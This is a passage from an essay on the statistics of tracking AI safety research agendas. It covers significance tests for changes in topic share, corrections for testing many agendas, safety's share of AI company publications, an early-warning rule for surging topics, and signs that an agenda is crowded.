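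Suppose a corpus has 800 documents a year and an agenda's share rises from 5% to 6%, or from 40 papers to 48. Then *z* is about 0.9. Chance would produce a change at least this large almost 40% of the time, and the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 1.2 percentage points to a rise of 3.2. For the same rise, *z* would reach 1.96 only if each year had about 4,000 documents.

Labelling error weakens the result further. If hand checks leave an uncertainty of ±1.2 percentage points on each year's corrected share, *z* drops to about 0.7.

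Chance is easier to rule out in a larger corpus. In the 2026 census of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, safety's share rose from 6.1% in 2025 to 8.3% in 2026, with about 12,000 accepted papers in each year. The difference has a *z* of 6.8, so chance is not a plausible explanation, but a change in labelling error could still explain the rise.

The formula also assumes that papers are independent, but one team may write several on the same agenda. If papers come in groups of size *m*, and *ρ* is the correlation between papers in a group, the variance grows by a factor of

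*1 + (m − 1) × ρ*

With groups of four and a correlation of 0.3, the variance almost doubles and the census *z* falls from 6.8 to 4.9. An analyst who knows which team wrote each paper can instead bootstrap by resampling whole teams.

### Smoothing and testing many agendas

Smoothing makes a chart easier to read, but it can change when a rise or fall appears to begin. Du and colleagues smoothed their two-monthly topic shares with a Gaussian kernel, a weighted average that gives nearby periods more weight. With their settings, each point gets about half its weight from its own period and 23% from each neighbouring one. A one-off spike of 10 percentage points would become a rise of 5 points in its own period and 2.3 points in the periods before and after, so the rise would seem to start two months early. Testing the raw counts and using the smoothed line only for display is therefore safer.

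Looking for peaks can also mislead. Du and colleagues conclude that topics fade abruptly, having found that the median topic took eight months to reach its largest share and only one month to lose half of it. Chance could explain part of that fast decline, because they included topics with as few as 15 papers. A topic that steadily averages two papers a month will typically have a best month of four or five over a year, then drop back to about two.

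Testing many agendas at once produces false alarms. If none of the shares of Silva's 19 safety subdomains had really changed, an analyst testing each one at the 5% level would still expect about one significant result. The chance of at least one would be 62% if the tests were independent.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 19 tests, a change then needs a *z* of about 3. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It sorts the *m* p-values (the probabilities of a change at least that large by chance) from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which

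*k-th smallest p-value ≤ (k ÷ m) × 0.05*

It then accepts the *k* changes with the smallest p-values. If the three smallest of 19 were 0.001, 0.004 and 0.007 and the others were all above 0.05, this method would accept three changes and Bonferroni would accept only one. An analyst who tests a single agenda because its chart looked striking has the same problem, since they have in effect looked at all the others.

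### Safety's share of what AI companies publish

Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, estimated trends from a small corpus of 59 posts from OpenAI since 2016, 86 from Anthropic since 2021 and 233 papers from Google DeepMind since 2023. A language model estimated the probability that each item was about safety from its title, and Finke rounded the result to yes or no. Finke then fitted a trend of joined straight segments for each company, with intervals that are presumably 90%.

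Safety's estimated share fell at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. Finke called Anthropic's fall "very robust", but according to the LessWrong version, the companies' intervals overlap or almost overlap.

The samples are small for estimating a trend. OpenAI's posts average about six a year, and if three of six were about safety, the 90% Wilson interval for that year would run from 22% to 78%. Fitting a trend narrows the interval by using data from other years, but the narrower interval is reliable only if the share changed as gradually as the model assumes.

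Overlap is also a poor test of whether two companies differ. Two 90% intervals of equal width can just touch even when the difference is significant at the 5% level (*z* = 2.3). An interval around the difference itself would be a direct test, both for two companies and for the change in one company's share between two dates.

Missing posts may matter more than any of this. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that the search seemed to cover Anthropic's main research page but not its separate alignment site, and listed 15 examples of posts it missed. If Anthropic put more of its safety posts on that site over time, safety's share of the main page would fall even if the company's research stayed the same. The intervals don't account for this error.

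Finke suggested using preprints and perhaps weighting them by number of authors. Much larger samples are possible. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* drew 1,178 safety and reliability papers from 9,439 papers on generative AI by companies and universities. But another commenter argued that companies rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable. If so, even a complete set of published papers can't show how a company divides its research.

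### An early-warning rule for sudden growth

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, tested whether paper counts can give advance warning of a surge. They extracted keywords from 80,814 papers accepted by five major AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. Their rule flags a topic that meets four conditions:

- It first reached three papers a year within the previous three years.
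- Its count grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years.
- It appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- It had between 5 and 300 papers in the latest year.

They fixed the thresholds using data from 2017–2021 and applied the rule to 223 topics in 2022. They then checked which topics had at least three times their 2022 count in any year from 2023 to 2025.

| | Surged | Did not surge |
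| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged in 2022 | 19 | 52 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 |

The rule's precision, the fraction of flagged topics that surged, was 27%. Its recall, the fraction of surges it flagged, was 63%. Across all topics, 13.5% surged, so a flagged topic was twice as likely to surge as an average one. With 71 flagged topics, the 95% interval for the precision runs from about 18% to 38%.

The test may overstate how well the rule works. Khanbayov and Kurban chose the four conditions after studying five past surges, including large language models and 3D Gaussian splatting (a way of representing scenes), which surged after 2021. Although they set the thresholds using earlier data, they drew on later events when choosing what to measure.

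The definition of a surge also uses paper counts rather than shares. The five conferences accepted 2.3 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so if the number of papers on a topic tripled over those years, the topic's share rose by only about a third.

The rule missed interpretability, which grew 4.4-fold, because the keyword was already in use before 2020. It flagged mechanistic interpretability when applied to 2025, as the topic had risen from 27 papers to 100 in a year. Du and colleagues classified mechanistic interpretability as a stable "plateau". The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Du and colleagues used popular preprints and measured shares, and their plateau category includes any topic that fits none of the others.

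A funder could use such a rule to decide which agendas to examine first. Reviewing the 71 flagged topics would have found 19 that later surged, compared with about 10 in a random 71. Reviewing a flagged topic is therefore worthwhile if spotting a surge early is worth at least 3.7 times the cost of the review. For an unflagged topic, it would have to be worth about 14 times the cost.

After the review, the funder might pay for shared tools before newcomers arrive, or check whether other funders already plan to support them. Cutting grants because of the flag alone would be hard to justify, since 73% of flagged topics didn't surge. The rule is also little help with the smallest agendas, such as control, because it was tested only on topics with at least ten papers in 2022.

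### More papers but a smaller ratio

In the arXiv counts from the genealogy of AI safety, interpretability papers rose more than ninefold, from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. Their ratio to the genealogy's deduplicated safety corpus fell from about 20% to 17%. Interpretability therefore seems to have grown slightly more slowly than safety research as a whole, even though the count alone makes it look as if it is filling up fast.

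Even that small fall is uncertain. The 2021 corpus has only 351 papers, and if the ratio were a true share, *z* for the change would be about −1.1. The direction of the change also depends on the starting year. The ratio dropped to 12% in 2024 before recovering, so a study whose data started in 2024 would show a sharp rise.

The ratio is also approximate, because the two counts come from different searches. If half of the interpretability papers matched the safety search in 2021 and 80% did in 2025, interpretability's true share of the safety corpus would have risen from about 10% to 14%.

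The genealogy's estimate that interpretability had about 37 times as many papers as its recorded grants would predict comes from this formula:

*papers relative to funding = agenda's papers ÷ (papers per grant dollar across the field × agenda's grant dollars)*

The recorded grants for interpretability total only $1.04 million, so a few missing ones could change the result greatly. About $84 million of the recorded grants had no specific agenda. If $10 million of that went to interpretability, the figure would fall from 37 to about 3.5. The calculation also leaves out private investment, including $50 million for the interpretability company Goodfire. Adding that would bring the figure below 1, making interpretability look better funded than average.

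Even complete grant data wouldn't show whether interpretability is crowded. A high ratio of papers to grant money could mean that the agenda needs more grants, or that it has enough money from other sources.

### Why a growing agenda may still have room

Researchers should move to an agenda when it becomes more promising, so growth can reflect good judgement. In a simple model, the value of the next paper is the agenda's importance divided by the number of papers already written. If the number of papers doubles but a discovery triples the agenda's importance, the next paper is worth 50% more than before.

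To distinguish crowding from importance, we need a measure of importance that doesn't depend on how much people publish. In *Academic Bubbles*, Lowery, Sockin and Tranchero (2026) studied 857,025 papers on human genes and measured each gene's importance by the number of diseases that genome-wide studies had linked to it. Papers on less-studied genes received about 0.2 fewer citations a year than papers on equally important but more-studied genes. The average for all papers was 2.85 citations a year.

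This gives researchers a reason to join a popular topic regardless of its value. In Lowery and colleagues' theoretical model, strong career incentives can keep researchers on a topic even after they receive bad news about it. In their data, senior researchers, whose careers presumably depend less on citations, chose less crowded genes.

Neglect doesn't prove low value either. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* concludes that researchers overlook highly promising genes that they could study with current technology. Alignment researchers can't easily repeat either analysis because they have no equivalent of genome-wide studies to show which agendas matter most.

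Crowding may also depend more on the number of papers than on the share. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans examined 90 million papers in 241 subjects and found that in fields with many papers a year, the same work tends to stay central and new ideas have trouble getting attention. An alignment agenda could reach that many papers a year even while its share was falling.

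### The case for and against share as an early indicator

Shares are still worth tracking. Anyone can calculate them from public records, and preprints can appear long before donors publish their annual totals. Dividing by the total also removes growth common to the whole field. A rise in an agenda's share across several outlets and definitions is good evidence that researchers are increasingly choosing it over other agendas, which is useful information for a funder looking for neglected work.

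A rising share may be a late sign of crowding, because publication takes time and many newcomers may have started work before the share moves. A funder who waits for a clear rise could add to a rush that is already under way.

Relabelling to suit funders can produce the opposite error, by raising an agenda's measured share when nobody has started a new project.

Papers also take very different amounts of effort. Suppose one agenda produces 60 papers that take a month each, and another produces 20 that take a year each. The first agenda accounts for 75% of the papers but 20% of the work. AI tools could widen such gaps if they speed up some kinds of research more than others.

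### Evidence about the value of another project

Duplicated results are more direct evidence of crowding than a rising share. A specialist could read a random sample of an agenda's papers from each of two years and count those whose main result someone had already published. A rise from 10 to 25 in samples of 100 would give a *z* of 2.8. The specialist should count deliberate replications separately, because they can be valuable.

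Replications provide weaker evidence if the teams aren't independent. Duede and Evans (2024), in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*, argue that the more scientists work together, the less their work adds to collective certainty. Ten interpretability papers that use the same model, data and tools may provide much less support for a finding than ten independent tests would.

Falling novelty is harder to interpret. Du and colleagues score a paper as more novel if its topic labels rarely occur together, so popularity alone lowers a combination's score. *In search of innovative potential* describes a study of 45 million papers in which average disruptiveness (how far papers break with earlier work) fell in every discipline. A fall within interpretability would therefore be weak evidence of crowding unless it was steeper than in other agendas.

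Citations offer another possible sign. Ma, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?*, sorted papers from seven conferences into nine fields and compared the growth of citations with the growth of papers:

*elasticity = (citations this year ÷ citations last year) ÷ (papers this year ÷ papers last year)*

In the field that includes interpretability, elasticity tended to be lower in years with more papers, with a rank correlation of −0.87. Seven of the other eight fields had the same pattern. This is consistent with diminishing returns, but the field also includes fairness and applications, and the correlation covers only ten years and could come from anything else that changed steadily over that decade. The paper also reports elasticities as low as −5.0, which its formula can't produce, so the calculation must have differed from the one described.

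Who cites the work also matters. *Limited diffusion of scientific knowledge forecasts collapse* (Kang, Danziger and colleagues, 2025) followed 28,504 biomedical subfields and measured to what extent their citations came from outside a close group of collaborators. By age 20, 77.5% of the subfields whose citations were least spread out had avoided a sharp drop in citations, compared with 90.9% of those whose citations were most spread out. More than 80% of the subfields that collapsed still received new grants afterwards, so continued funding was a poor sign of a subfield's health. However, a drop in citations measures lost attention, and small, close-knit groups may be necessary when an agenda is new.

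Funders also need to consider who would do the work without their funding. IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* combined paper counts with a judgement of companies' incentives to pursue each approach. One commenter asked why control wasn't on the report's list of areas likely to progress slowly, since it had no papers and companies seemed to have little incentive to work on it. Another objected that counting papers ignores their quality.

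A funder's records may hold the most direct evidence of crowding, because the proposals it narrowly rejected show what another grant would have paid for. If the best rejected proposals on interpretability are stronger than those on scalable oversight, interpretability probably has more room for funding, even if its share of the literature is much larger. The same reviewers would need to score both groups, because specialists may rate proposals in their own field more generously.
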